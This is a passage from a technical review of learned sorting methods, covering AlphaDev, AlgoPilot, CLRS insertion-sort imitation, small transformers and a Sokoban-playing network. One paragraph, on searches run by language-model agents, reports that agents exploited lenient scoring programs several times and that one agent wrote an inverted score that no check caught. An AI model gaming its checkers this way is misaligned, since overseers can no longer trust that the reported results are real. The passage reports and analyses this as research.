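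The interface helps explain why only correctness carried over to longer lists. The agent's decisions depend on local comparisons, which mean the same thing at every length, so a rule that never reports a wrong position on a short list probably won't report one on a long list either. This reasoning doesn't apply to the number of steps, because training never penalizes the agent for the steps its rule would take on a list of 1,000.

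On a third task, the knapsack problem, an agent trained from scratch on reward alone beat both an agent trained with imitation and the teacher, a program that tries selections in turn. The task is to choose items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. The agent earned a reward whenever it improved on the best selection found so far, so useful feedback came often. But the teacher was easy to beat, because its selections were only slightly better than packing items in the order they come. On 640 items, with 20 steps allowed per item, the agent's selections were worth 164.6 on average and the teacher's 163.4. The weights and values were random numbers between 0 and 1 and the limit was half the total weight, so packing items in order would give about 160, while the best selection is worth about 260.

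### A full view that generalised

Li and colleagues' two sorting interfaces differed in what the network could observe, the available actions, the type of network and the teacher. The failure of the full view therefore doesn't show that too much information caused it. *Neural Logic Machines*, published a year earlier, reports a sorter that also received every pairwise comparison and could swap any two items, yet it worked on lists five times longer than those in training.

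In training, the agent received a reward of 1 for sorting a list of m items within 2m swaps and lost 0.01 for each swap, with no credit for partial progress. Training began with lists of four items. Even an agent that swaps at random will often sort such a list within eight swaps, so it can earn the reward often enough to learn from it. The agent moved on to longer lists, up to ten items, by passing tests, and the last test required a perfect score. Half of its practice lists were ones it had failed before.

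All ten training runs passed the last test, each using at most 1,000 practice lists. The trained agent then sorted all 1,000 random test lists at lengths 10 and 50. It averaged 8 swaps for 10 items and 45 for 50, close to the minimum possible. The developers describe the task as easy, since an agent that receives every comparison can sort a list by repeatedly swapping any two items that are out of order.

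Li and colleagues' graph network also received every comparison and could run on lists of any length. The most likely reason for the difference is how the two networks combine information about many items. The Neural Logic Machine scores each possible swap by applying the same small network to every pair of items. This small network takes as input facts about the two items and a summary of how they relate to the others. Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021) explain in *Differentiable Logic Machines* that the summary consists of maximums and minimums, which correspond to the logical phrases "there is" and "for all".

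The network can check whether there is a smaller item to the right of a given item by assigning 1 to each other item that is both smaller and to the right, assigning 0 to the rest, and taking the maximum. The maximum is 1 if such an item exists and 0 otherwise, whatever the length of the list.

Li and colleagues' graph network took an average instead. If exactly one item meets the description, the average over the other items is 0.11 in a list of 10, 0.05 in a list of 20 and 0.02 in a list of 50. If a network trained on lists of 10 to 20 items learned to treat anything above 0.04 as "yes", it would give the wrong answer at length 50. In a list of five, the average is 0.25, which is also outside the training range. This would explain why the full view failed on both shorter and longer lists, though neither group tested this directly.

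Networks that average can still, in principle, generalise to larger inputs. *On the Expressiveness and Generalization of Hypergraph Neural Networks* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that applies to networks of this kind, whether they use maximums or averages rounded to a fixed number of decimals. If such a network can solve a task at every size, then there is a size N such that any network of the same design that is correct on all inputs up to N is also correct on all larger ones. This holds because limited precision allows only finitely many different networks. Each faulty one fails on some input, so N only has to be large enough to include a failure of each.

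The theorem's conditions are hard to meet, however. Training has to cover every input up to size N, and the theorem doesn't give a practical value for N. Ten different items alone can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, far more than the 1,000 practice lists in the sorting experiment. The network must also be able to solve the task at every size. A network that relied on an average rounded to two decimals couldn't do this, because the average would round to 0 when only one item in 1,000 met the description, and the network would miss that item.

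Training by reward may also have helped the Neural Logic Machine, because many different swaps lead to a sorted list, while an imitator has to choose the same swap as its teacher. But reward made only a slight difference with Li and colleagues' full view. In the Neural Logic Machines experiments, a more conventional memory network trained by reward sorted only 90 per cent of lists of 50, even with the same comparisons. When it succeeded, it took an average of 987 swaps, compared with about 612 for bubble sort.

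The Neural Logic Machine makes few swaps, but it has to process every pair of items before each swap. For 50 items, it processes 2,450 ordered pairs about 45 times. The total work grows as n³, and the developers suggest keeping the number of objects below about 1,000. Li and colleagues' local interface keeps the work per step constant, which is why they could test it on lists of 100,000.

The Neural Logic Machine's rules are hidden in its network's weights, so its developers could not prove that it sorts correctly. To address this, Zimmer and colleagues replaced the small networks in the design with weighted combinations of logical ANDs and ORs. Training gradually pushes these weights towards a definite choice, so the result can be converted into a logical formula for choosing the next swap. Such a formula would apply to lists of every length, so a proof that it always leads to a sorted list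 would cover even lists too long to test.

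## AlphaDev, AlgoPilot and the search for sorting programs

In Zimmer and colleagues' design, the network's rules become a logical formula, which can then sort without the network. An ordinary program can do the same, and some researchers have trained networks to write sorting programs instead of sorting lists themselves. The program, rather than the network, must then generalise to new lists. The network needs to write only one correct program, instead of choosing correctly at every step on every new list. A tester can check each program by reading it, running it on every relevant input or proving it correct, and can discard those that fail.

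### Assembly instructions as moves

The best-known system of this kind is DeepMind's AlphaDev, which Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. It writes programs in assembly language, where each instruction corresponds closely to a single processor operation. The main instructions copy a value between memory and a register (one of the processor's few fast storage slots), compare two registers, or copy a value only if the last comparison had a certain result.

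AlphaDev treats writing a routine as a single-player game in which each move adds an instruction. After each move, the environment runs the unfinished program on a set of test lists. The network then receives the program so far and the resulting contents of memory and registers. The reward has one part for correct outputs and another for speed. As in AlphaNPI, the network guides a tree search and learns to predict which moves the search will favour. For lists of three to five items, AlphaDev started without any example of a sorting program.

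Measuring running time is slow, so for programs without branches (jumps that depend on a comparison), AlphaDev's reward was based on the number of instructions instead. In such programs, length and running time are almost perfectly correlated. The routines that sort any list of up to five items need branches, and among these, longer programs tended to be faster, so a reward based on measured time worked better.

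The table shows the results for fixed lengths. The last column gives the reduction in running time when Mankowitz and colleagues put the routines into a standard C++ library and sorted 32-bit whole numbers on three types of processor.

| Items | AlphaDev's instructions | Best human program | Reduction in library's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 51–60% |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 58–70% |
| 5 | 42 | 46 | 61–71% |

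(For five items, the library uses a 43-instruction version, which translated better into C++.)

The routine for three items can't sort four. The library calls these routines from a larger sort, written by people, that divides a long list into short pieces. AlphaDev therefore never had to generalise to longer lists, and its routines make little difference to how long they take to sort. The library sorted 262,144 whole numbers 1.7 per cent faster on an ARM processor and 1.0 per cent faster on an Intel one, with no clear change on an AMD one. With floating-point numbers, the Intel processor took 1.2 per cent longer than before.

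### Thirteen tests for three items

The fixed-size routines only copy and compare values, so their behavior depends only on the order of the items. Three items have 13 possible orders: six with all items different, six with two equal, and one with all three equal. A routine that passes one test for each order sorts every list of three numbers. Four items need 75 tests and five need 541. Ties need their own tests because instructions that copy on "less" or on "greater" both do nothing when the items are equal, so a program could sort every list of different items and still corrupt a list with a tie.

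AlphaDev's reward used this complete set of tests, so a perfect correctness score was itself a proof that the program sorted correctly. A program could not get that score through a shortcut based on the spread of the training values.

Eight items have 545,835 possible orders, counting ties, which is too many to test after every move. The zero-one principle would reduce them to 256 strings of zeros and ones, but it doesn't hold for programs like these. Mankowitz and colleagues give a program of 26 instructions that sorts every string of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. The principle holds for sorting networks because they only exchange the two items they have just compared, whereas a conditional copy can move a third value. Mankowitz and colleagues restored the principle by forbidding conditional copies that could break it. A modified AlphaDev, given correct but longer programs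 as demonstrations, then found programs for six, seven and eight items that were shorter than the human ones by three, two and one instructions respectively.

### A new algorithm or one copy fewer

Mankowitz and colleagues call AlphaDev's routines "hitherto unknown". Whether they are new algorithms depends on how much one makes of a single saved instruction. To sort items a, b and c, the usual network works like this:

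- Put b and c in order, and call them low and high.
- Compare a with high. The larger goes last. Call the smaller m.
- Compare m with low. The smaller goes first and the larger goes in the middle.

The usual code copies m before the last step, in case m belongs first. But m is either a or high, and high can't be smaller than low. So if m is smaller than low, it must be a, which is still in its original register. AlphaDev's version omits the copy and uses a. It still makes three comparisons, the fewest that can always sort three items.

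Justine (2023), who wrote a C library, shows in the post *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* that the older code gives the right answer with or without this copy. On that view, AlphaDev deleted a line that did nothing. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, give a reason to think more highly of the deletion. Standard compiler optimisations can't remove the copy, because doing so requires reasoning about which values can be the smallest.

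Most of AlphaDev's speed-up came from something other than the saved instruction. Its routine for four items is exactly as long as the human one, yet the library's time for sorting four items fell by 58 to 70 per cent. Replacing the library's branching code with branch-free code can explain this drop. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, had already obtained large speed-ups by using branch-free sorting networks for the short pieces in quicksort.

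The benefit also depends on the surrounding sort. Justine's own quicksort processed 255 megabytes per second with AlphaDev's routines and 275 without them. In *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance*, Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) report that AlphaDev's routines made quicksort 1.5 times as fast on already sorted lists of 10,000 items. Their baseline was classical quicksort, whereas Justine's version already used insertion sort for lists of up to 32 items, which may account for much of the difference.

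One of the stronger claims about AlphaDev, that no program for sorting three items has fewer than 17 instructions, was wrong as stated. Mankowitz and colleagues based it on a brute-force search covering about 10^32 programs. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives a program with 14 instructions, which uses a loop, and one with 15, which has no branches but looks up positions in a table. The minimum of 17 can therefore hold only for the instructions that the search allowed. Neri also wrote a plain C++ version, and in six tests AlphaDev's routine took 6 to 29 per cent longer than that version.

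Learning wasn't necessary to find the fixed-size routines either. Ullrich and Hack's search uses no neural network. It builds programs one instruction at a time, merges those that behave identically on every order of the items, and drops those that seem to make little progress. On an ordinary computer, it took 97 milliseconds for three items, 2.4 seconds for four and 11 minutes for five. They report that AlphaDev took 6 minutes, 30 minutes and about 17 hours on far more powerful hardware. Using a slower, exhaustive version of their search, they proved that four items need at least 20 instructions, not counting those that load and store the items. Adding four loads and four stores gives 28, the length of AlphaDev's routine.

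AlphaDev did better against a more general search method, which makes random changes to a program and usually keeps the improvements. When Mankowitz and colleagues started this method from an empty program, it never found the shortest routines, although it examined up to 31 trillion programs in some tasks, compared with at most 12 million for AlphaDev. Reward can therefore guide a search well when nobody has designed a search method for the task.

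The fixed-size routines are more fairly described as "an optimisation of a known algorithm". The routines for variable lengths are more plausibly new. For a list of up to four items, the human benchmark uses a separate sorting network for each length. AlphaDev's program instead sorts the first three items and then, if there is a fourth, puts it in its place. This takes 37 instructions instead of 66, and a version that AlphaDev optimised for speed ran about 5 per cent faster than the benchmark. The method is not entirely new, though, because insertion sort also adds one item at a time to a sorted group.

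### Programs with loops and searches with checkers

A program that sorts lists of any length needs a loop, and no finite set of tests like AlphaDev's can cover every list it could be given. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) reports an automated search that found such a program in assembly language. The program was comb sort, a variant of bubble sort that first compares items far apart and reduces the gap by a quarter on each pass. The researchers could recognise the method by reading about twenty lines of code, which is rarely possible with a neural network's weights.

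DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses language models to write the programs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and a scoring function that the system can't modify. The models propose changes to existing programs, the scoring function tests the results, and the better programs become the starting points for further changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports new mathematical constructions found this way, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the method to encryption code.

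*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve does no training on the target problem. It uses the score to select programs, not to update a network's weights. Its language models have also learned from human-written code, including every standard sorting algorithm. So even a correct, fast sort from AlphaEvolve would be poor evidence that sorting can be learned from reward alone.

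In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) applied a similar search to sorting networks, with language-model agents also choosing the problem and writing the checker. They looked for a small network that sorts 31 items and matched the published record of 180 comparisons. Another agent, which never saw that checker, wrote its own and used it to confirm the result. A complete check is feasible because, by the zero-one principle, it only has to cover the roughly 2.1 billion strings of 31 zeros and ones.

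A search of this kind can still take a shortcut if the checker is too lenient. In Ganesan's experiments, agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round. In one of three fully autonomous runs, an agent wrote a score that pointed in the wrong direction, and none of the system's other checks caught the mistake.

### A second model in AlgoPilot's reward

AlgoPilot combines the two approaches. An agent first learns to sort, and a language model then turns a record of the agent's operations into a program. Xiaoxin Yin, an independent researcher, wrote *AlgoPilot* alone and ran the experiments on one graphics processor.

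The first agent could only compare the items at two positions and swap the pair it had just compared. It knew the length of the list and the result of each comparison but never saw the items. It earned 1 for a swap that moved a smaller item forward and 0.5 for finishing the sort, and it lost 0.3 per step. This is a shaped reward, and much of it comes from useful swaps.

The agent succeeded in about 95 per cent of attempts at lengths 12 and 14, slightly less often than on shorter lists. At length 16, training achieved no significant success. The agent could use up to 3n² operations on a list of n items, which is always enough for bubble sort, since it needs at most n(n − 1) comparisons and swaps in total.

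One published run on six items shows why Yin could find no pattern in the agent's operations. The agent starts with positions 0 and 4, then moves to 2 and 3, then to 4 and 5. The run sorts the list, and its nine comparisons are enough to establish the full order. But one is redundant, because the agent compares positions 3 and 4 again after putting them in order, although neither item has moved since.

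To get more regular behaviour, Yin generated 1.5 million random Python functions, each with one loop inside another and a compare-and-swap step in the middle. A small language model learned to predict the traces of these functions. The agent then trained again with an extra term in its reward for each action:

0.02 × ln p

Here p is the probability the language model assigns to the action. Since p is at most 1, the term is never positive. It is -0.014 for an action with a probability of 0.5 and -0.138 for one with a probability of 0.001. Both are small compared with the reward of 1 for a useful swap, but the difference can determine the choice between two equally useful actions.

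On lists of eight items, the agent now swept along the list comparing neighbours, much as bubble sort does. It succeeded only about 95 per cent of the time, and the traces that Yin examined differed from bubble sort in three to five places. Yin gave ten of these traces to GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, told it that some actions might be missing or unnecessary, and asked for a function that would produce the traces. The model wrote a correct bubble sort each time.

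The final program is thus more reliable than the agent it came from, and the improvement came from GPT-4o-mini. Yin concedes that the model probably knew bubble sort already, but argues that anyone with basic programming experience could have worked out the algorithm from the trace. That is plausible for a trace with so few gaps, though that person would still have to decide which of the agent's departures from the pattern are mistakes.

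The model trained on random functions contributed more than a general preference for tidy behaviour. Its functions all have two nested loops, so they include neither merge sort nor quicksort in their usual forms. They do include bubble sort. The generator picks the two items to compare from seven expressions, one of five tests for the result, and one of two inner loops. If all these choices are equally likely, about one function in 105 is bubble sort, counting versions that also swap equal items. (The code printed in the paper looks up positions in the original list even after a swap, so the recorded traces of these functions may not be correct bubble sorts.)

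Nobody told the language model which functions sort, and the agent still had to find useful swaps through reward, so this guidance is weaker than imitating a teacher that can sort. But the extra term scores each step by how closely it resembles program traces, rather than scoring results or states. Only the first agent therefore learned from reward alone, with a generous shaped reward. The second agent's behaviour is readable because it is regular, and that regularity came from examples of how programs behave.

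Yin could test how much the examples revealed about the solution by removing bubble sort and its close variants from the random functions and training the agent again. Yin reports no such experiment and gives results for the guided agent only on lists of eight elements.

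## Networks trained to imitate insertion sort

Yin's language model steered an agent towards behaviour that resembles a program. Other researchers train a network directly on the steps of one chosen algorithm, hoping it will still copy them correctly on longer lists. For insertion sort, this has worked best when the researchers built much of the algorithm into the network. Networks with less of it built in tend to reach the answer in some other way, which may or may not be a correct way to sort.

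### Training on hints

The standard benchmark for this approach is CLRS, which covers 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* and is named after its authors' initials. In *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) ran each algorithm on random inputs and recorded its intermediate states, which they call hints.

The network treats the list as a graph with one node per item. Each node starts with the item's value and its position in the list. At every step, each node receives messages from all the others, combines them, and updates its own set of numbers. All nodes use the same weights at every step, so the network can run on a list of any length. At the end, a decoder makes each item point to the one that should come just before it in sorted order, and the smallest item points to itself.

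On the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the hints for insertion sort give these orders in turn:

- 2, 5, 4, 3, 1
- 2, 4, 5, 3, 1
- 2, 3, 4, 5, 1
- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

They also mark which item the algorithm is inserting and where it goes. The textbook version moves an item left one place at a time, but Veličković and colleagues record each insertion as a single step, because a node that receives messages from all the others can compute its position at once.

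Training minimises the sum of two kinds of error:

L = L_output + Σₜ L_hint(t)

L_output measures errors in the final pointers, and L_hint(t) measures errors in the hints that the network predicts for step t. The network uses its predicted hints as input to its next step, though during training the correct hints replace them half the time.

Veličković and colleagues trained several types of network on 1,000 lists of 16 random numbers between 0 and 1, then tested them on lists of 64. The table gives the share of pointers that were correct for insertion sort.

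| Network | 16 items | 64 items |
|---|---|---|
| Message-passing network | 96.7% | 19.8% |
| Graph attention network | 95.2% | 29.5% |
| Memory network | 94.4% | 71.4% |
| Deep Sets (no messages between items) | 89.6% | 41.0% |
| Pointer graph network | 84.6% | 44.4% |

The network that did best on short lists did worst on long ones. Even the memory network, with 71.4 per cent of its pointers correct, got about 18 of the 64 wrong in an average list, and one wrong pointer is enough to make the sorted order incorrect.

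The numbers in the longer lists are also closer together. When 16 random numbers lie between 0 and 1, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is 1/17, or about 0.06. With 64 numbers it is 1/65, or about 0.015. A network that cannot distinguish close values will therefore do worse on longer lists, even if the length itself causes no difficulty. The position values also get closer together, since they are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 at every length. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi et al., 2022) lists such shifts in the inputs among the benchmark's main weaknesses, along with unrepresentative data and uninformative validation scores.

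### Sorted answers before insertion sort has finished

In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) examined whether a network trained to imitate insertion sort follows the algorithm at all. They trained the benchmark's official baseline and recorded the output and hint parts of the loss separately. The output loss fell quickly, but the hint loss hardly changed, and accuracy on a representative hint stayed low at every step of the algorithm. Their loss curves cover 1,000 training steps, a tenth of the benchmark's usual number, so the network might have learned the hints better with more training.

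They then applied the output decoder, which normally runs only after the last step, to the network's state at every earlier step. Across 64 lists of 16 items, the decoder's output was already fully sorted for 5 lists at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4, and 52 at step 10.

Insertion sort itself finished 5 of these 64 lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15. This is expected, because 16 items need 15 insertions, and the last insertion changes nothing only if the last item is already the largest. That happens in one random list in 16, or 4 in 64.

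This is good evidence that the network doesn't follow insertion sort. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call its behaviour shortcut learning, because the network reaches the output early without following the steps. But Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean reliance on a regularity that may not hold elsewhere, and finishing early doesn't imply that the network relies on one.

### Sorting by counting

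A correct sorting method that would also finish early is to count, for each item, how many others are smaller. An item with no smaller ones goes first, an item with one smaller goes second, and so on. In the list 0.91, 0.93, 0.92, 0.95, 0.94, the counts are 0, 2, 1, 4 and 3, so the items go to positions 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4. The rule that maps values directly to positions sent all five items to the last position.

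Sorting by counting compares every pair of items, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 items, while insertion sort needs about 73 on average. But in a fully connected network, every item receives information from every other at each step, so all 120 comparisons can happen at once. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) gives this method as a short program in a language for describing what transformers can compute. Each position selects the positions with smaller items, counts them, and uses the count as its item's target position.

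The message-passing network in the benchmark combines messages by taking their maximum, which makes counting awkward but allows an even simpler method. The output only has to identify the item just before each one in sorted order, which is the largest of the smaller items. The network can find this predecessor in one step by taking, for each item, the maximum of the messages from smaller items. With exact comparisons, this also works on every list of distinct items.

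The rule that maps values to positions would also finish in one step, so an early answer could come from either a correct parallel sort or a shortcut. Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge that an early answer doesn't prove which procedure the network uses, and that they applied the decoder at steps where it doesn't normally run.

The decoder also complicates the result because it does some of the sorting itself. It scores every pair of items to choose a pointer. Items in the Deep Sets network exchange no messages, so the decoder probably has to do most of the comparing, yet that network still got 89.6 per cent of pointers right at length 16. A sorted list at step 4 may therefore depend a good deal on the decoder as well as on the four steps before it.

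Tests on other inputs would be more informative. One would keep the lists at 16 items but restrict their values to a small interval, which would not affect an exact counting sort. Another would use longer lists with the same gaps between values as in training, to separate the effect of length from the effect of having values close together. Mylonas and Spyropoulos ran their diagnosis only on lists of 16, so we can't tell from it which kind of procedure their baseline had learned.

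The benchmark's scores at length 64 show that its standard networks had not learned an exact sort of any kind, but their departure from insertion sort is not a good explanation for this. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, trained newer networks without hints on lists of 4 to 16 items, and these did better at length 64 than a standard network trained with hints.

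| Training | Correct pointers, 64 items |
|---|---|
| Standard network, insertion sort hints | 75.3% |
| Standard network, no hints | 77.3% |
| Modified network, no hints | 90.7% |
| Modified network, no hints, extra term for order | 98.7% |

The modified network no longer received the items' positions, which aren't needed to sort distinct items. At each step, an additional round of communication replaced the one that normally carries the hints. The extra term in the last row used pairs of lists whose values differ but have the same relative order, such as 0.91, 0.93, 0.92 and 1, 3, 2. Training pushed the network to represent both lists in a pair alike at every step, which favours comparison sorts in general but no particular one.

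These networks also seem to sort in parallel. Without hints, almost all the pointers reached their final values in the first few steps. The modified network scored between 89.7 and 91.1 per cent whether the number of steps was proportional to n, n log n or n². A network that inserted one item at a time would need more steps on longer lists, and its pointers would reach their final values gradually.

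So networks that reach their answers early can generalise better than networks trained to follow the algorithm. Still, an accuracy of 98.7 per cent leaves an average of 0.8 wrong pointers in a list of 64, so even the best network does not sort exactly. The test is also fairly mild. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023), which introduces a harder version of the benchmark, points out that the original only tests inputs up to four times the training size. It also cites several studies that found hints did not necessarily help.

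### A network with six roles

To make a network follow insertion sort faithfully, Mylonas and Spyropoulos gave it much less freedom. Each position in the list communicates only with its left and right neighbours. It holds a value and has one of six roles: the left side of the current comparison, the right side, the place where the current insertion began, the place where the next one will begin, both the right side and the starting place, or none of these.

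After every step, the network has to convert its internal numbers back into one of these roles. It can carry forward only that role and the values themselves. It also doesn't have to learn to compare numbers, because the environment indicates which of two neighbours is larger.

Take the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, in which the first three items are already in order and the 3 comes next. The correct steps are:

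| Comparison | Action | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | Swap, and move the comparison one place left | 2, 4, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 and 3 | Swap, and move the comparison one place left | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 |
| 2 and 3 | Leave them, and begin the next insertion at the 7 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 |

In the last step, the position that holds the 7 has to take on a new role, but this depends on the comparison that ends the insertion, which happens three places away. The design therefore includes an extra node that receives information about every pair of neighbours and sends a summary to every position.

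At each step, the network was trained on the correct role of every position, the correct values, and whether the current insertion continued or ended. This last signal applied directly to the extra node. During training, the network received the correct state before each prediction, but in testing it ran on its own predictions.

After training only on lists of 16, the network sorted every test list at lengths 16, 64 and 128. This is hard because one wrong role can make all the later steps wrong. The network makes one comparison per step, and insertion sort needs about 4,200 comparisons on a random list of 128.

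The designers supplied a great deal, including the comparisons, the roles and the correct result of every step. That left roughly a small table of rules to learn, covering when to swap and how the roles move. A longer list brings more steps but few new situations, as with the index variables in Li and colleagues' restricted interface.

Even so, the network sorted no lists without the third signal, not even at length 16. The correct roles already imply when an insertion has ended, since the next one begins at that moment, and the extra node had access to the comparison that decides it. But training on roles and values did not teach the network to use this information. Discrete roles may help a network repeat a correct rule reliably, but they don't ensure that it finds the rule.

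The trained network may also not work at every length. The extra node's summary is a weighted average over all pairs of neighbours, counted in both directions, and only two of the entries averaged concern the current comparison. As with the averages in Li and colleagues' graph network, a longer list can dilute the relevant information. If the network gave each of those two entries 1,000 times the weight of any other, they would make up 88.8 per cent of the summary for a list of 128 but only 9 per cent for a list of 10,000. The actual weights may be more favourable.

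### Checking every transition

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) avoid such averages in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, the work that inspired this design. Each node in their network accepts exactly one message per step, chosen by what they call hard attention. Every node and connection is in one of a fixed number of states. Numerical values are not part of these states and affect only which message a node accepts, while a separate module moves, adds or increments them.

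They trained this network with hints on six graph problems, such as finding shortest paths, but not on sorting. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes, and the network made no mistakes on test graphs of up to 1,600. Results from an earlier design, the pointer graph network, show how misleading a score per node can be. On breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node, the earlier network got 98.5 per cent of nodes right in the largest graphs but did not get any whole graph right.

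A node's next state depends only on a few discrete states and one message, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could list and check every possible transition. They also checked that numerical values influence the choice of message in the intended way. Together, these checks guarantee that the network follows the algorithm on graphs of any size. Cai and colleagues' proof for recursive bubble sort uses the same kind of argument, but relies on short recursive calls instead of a finite set of states.

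A node that accepts one message at a time can't average over its neighbours in a single step, and for the same reason it couldn't count the smaller items in a list that quickly. This restriction makes a sequential algorithm easier to verify, partly because it rules out some parallel ones.

The guarantee also depends on training with hints. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained the network on breadth-first search without them, it never reached a perfect score. Given k states, it tended to label nodes by their distance from the start, and it failed on nodes more than k steps away. Zaremba and colleagues' controllers had similarly used spare memory to count steps. Breadth-first search needs only two node states and two connection states, and a network limited to those would have no spare states for such labels. A perfect score on sufficiently varied graphs would then imply that it worked at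 every size, but nobody had managed to train such a network without hints.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trains a neural controller, extracts a discrete model from it by a fixed rule, and verifies that this model agrees exactly with the target algorithm. This verification covers the extracted model and extends to the neural network only under further assumptions.

### How small transformers sort

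Transformers learn to sort without hints if they write out the answer one number at a time. A transformer's attention layer lets each position draw information from other positions, with weights that depend on their contents. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studied a transformer with one attention layer, trained on lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50.

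One analysis describes the network's method as two circuits. The first directs attention to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one just written, and the second copies that number to the output. For example, after writing 3 for the list 8, 3, 5, the network attends to the 5 and writes it next. This method correctly sorts distinct numbers, but it resembles selection sort more than insertion sort.

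The training data also affected what the network's two attention heads, which are parallel parts of the layer, learned to do. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted list were 4.7 apart on average, the heads learned to handle separate ranges of numbers. When the average gap was 2.2, one head copied numbers while the other partly suppressed the copying. With the larger gap, dividing the ranges between the heads reduced the error on ordinary lists but not on lists with closer numbers.

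Results on longer lists are mixed. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), transformers generalised strongly to lists of 50 items when the maximum training length was 35 or more. The paper also reports no generalisation after training on sequences of a single length. In *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks* (2022), two-layer transformers sorted fewer whole lists correctly as length increased, but still did very well if up to 5 per cent of the predictions were allowed to be wrong. Both results depended on details of the training data or how the network represented positions.

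Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, found that even networks trained identically can learn different procedures. They trained two-layer transformers on lists of 16 different whole numbers, changing only the random starting weights. All the networks sorted such lists perfectly, but removing the second attention layer made no difference in some and reduced accuracy to zero in the others.

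Only the networks that used both layers kept almost all of their accuracy on longer lists. They did so even though every training list had the same length, contrary to the 2023 result. The difference may be because Gatmiry and colleagues left out position encodings, so their networks could not learn a rule tied to explicit position numbers.

Networks that used the one-layer solution had trouble with numbers that were close together. They failed to sort shuffled lists of consecutive numbers, even short ones. About one in 8 × 10¹⁷ lists of 16 whole numbers from 1 to 128 is of this kind. Training covered roughly 250 million lists, so it almost certainly never included one, and a random test would not either.

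When the range of values is fixed, longer lists inevitably contain numbers that are closer together. If a random list of 16 different numbers from 1 to 128 is sorted, an eighth of the neighbouring pairs differ by 1. In a list of 64 it is half the pairs, and in a list of 128 it is all of them. A network can therefore fail on longer lists because it has trouble with close numbers, which a well-chosen list of 16 would also have revealed.

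In the two-layer networks, the first layer mostly handles numbers whose successor is close, and the second handles larger gaps. There is also evidence that the first layer gives the second an upper limit for the next number, so that the second has to search only a small range. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the second layer to attend to a number they chose, the network nearly always output that number.

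Which solution a network learned depended on small differences at the start. When both layers had a starting scale of 0.01, 26 of 100 networks used both layers. All of them did when the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead. A researcher who trained only a few networks could easily have concluded either that transformers can learn to sort longer lists or that they can't.

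The two-layer networks succeeded, but they learned only a finite set of numbers and never saw duplicates, so the longest list they could be given contains every number once. Sorting that list only requires counting upwards. The experiment did not test whether the same procedure would work with numbers the network has never seen.

In a second task, finding the smallest number in a list, the one-layer solutions generalised better than the two-layer ones. The two-layer solutions made mistakes when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is rare in lists of 16 but common in longer ones. They handled some lists with duplicates better, but this didn't make up for those mistakes as the lists grew.

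## A planning procedure inside a Sokoban player

Gatmiry and colleagues trained small transformers on correct answers, then looked inside them and worked out how they sort. Other researchers have looked inside a network trained only by reward to play the puzzle game Sokoban. They report that it learned a planning procedure, although nobody had built one in or shown it a solution.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The game is PSPACE-complete, so there is almost certainly no fast method for solving every level. Unlike sorting, it therefore has no standard procedure to compare the network with.

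### The network and its reward

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). "Model-free" means that the system has no separate model of the game for trying out moves. Several earlier systems for such puzzles had a simulator or a search tree built in.

Each of the DRC's three layers keeps a set of numbers for every square of the grid. An update recalculates a square's numbers mainly from the numbers at that square and its neighbours, using the same weights for every square, much as the Neural GPU updates its columns. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, for nine updates in a row, and keeps the resulting numbers for the next move.

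The agent earned 10 for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for each step. The rewards for moving boxes on and off targets are shaping rewards. Apart from the discount, they have the form that Ng, Harada and Russell showed does not change which policies are optimal, with the number of boxes on targets as the potential. This number reveals less about the solution than a count of inversions does in sorting, because putting the nearest box on the nearest target may block the others.

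Guez and colleagues trained the network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and an 8 × 8 playing area. After a billion steps, it solved 99 per cent of new levels from the same source. On levels with seven boxes, its success rate was only 3.5 per cent lower.

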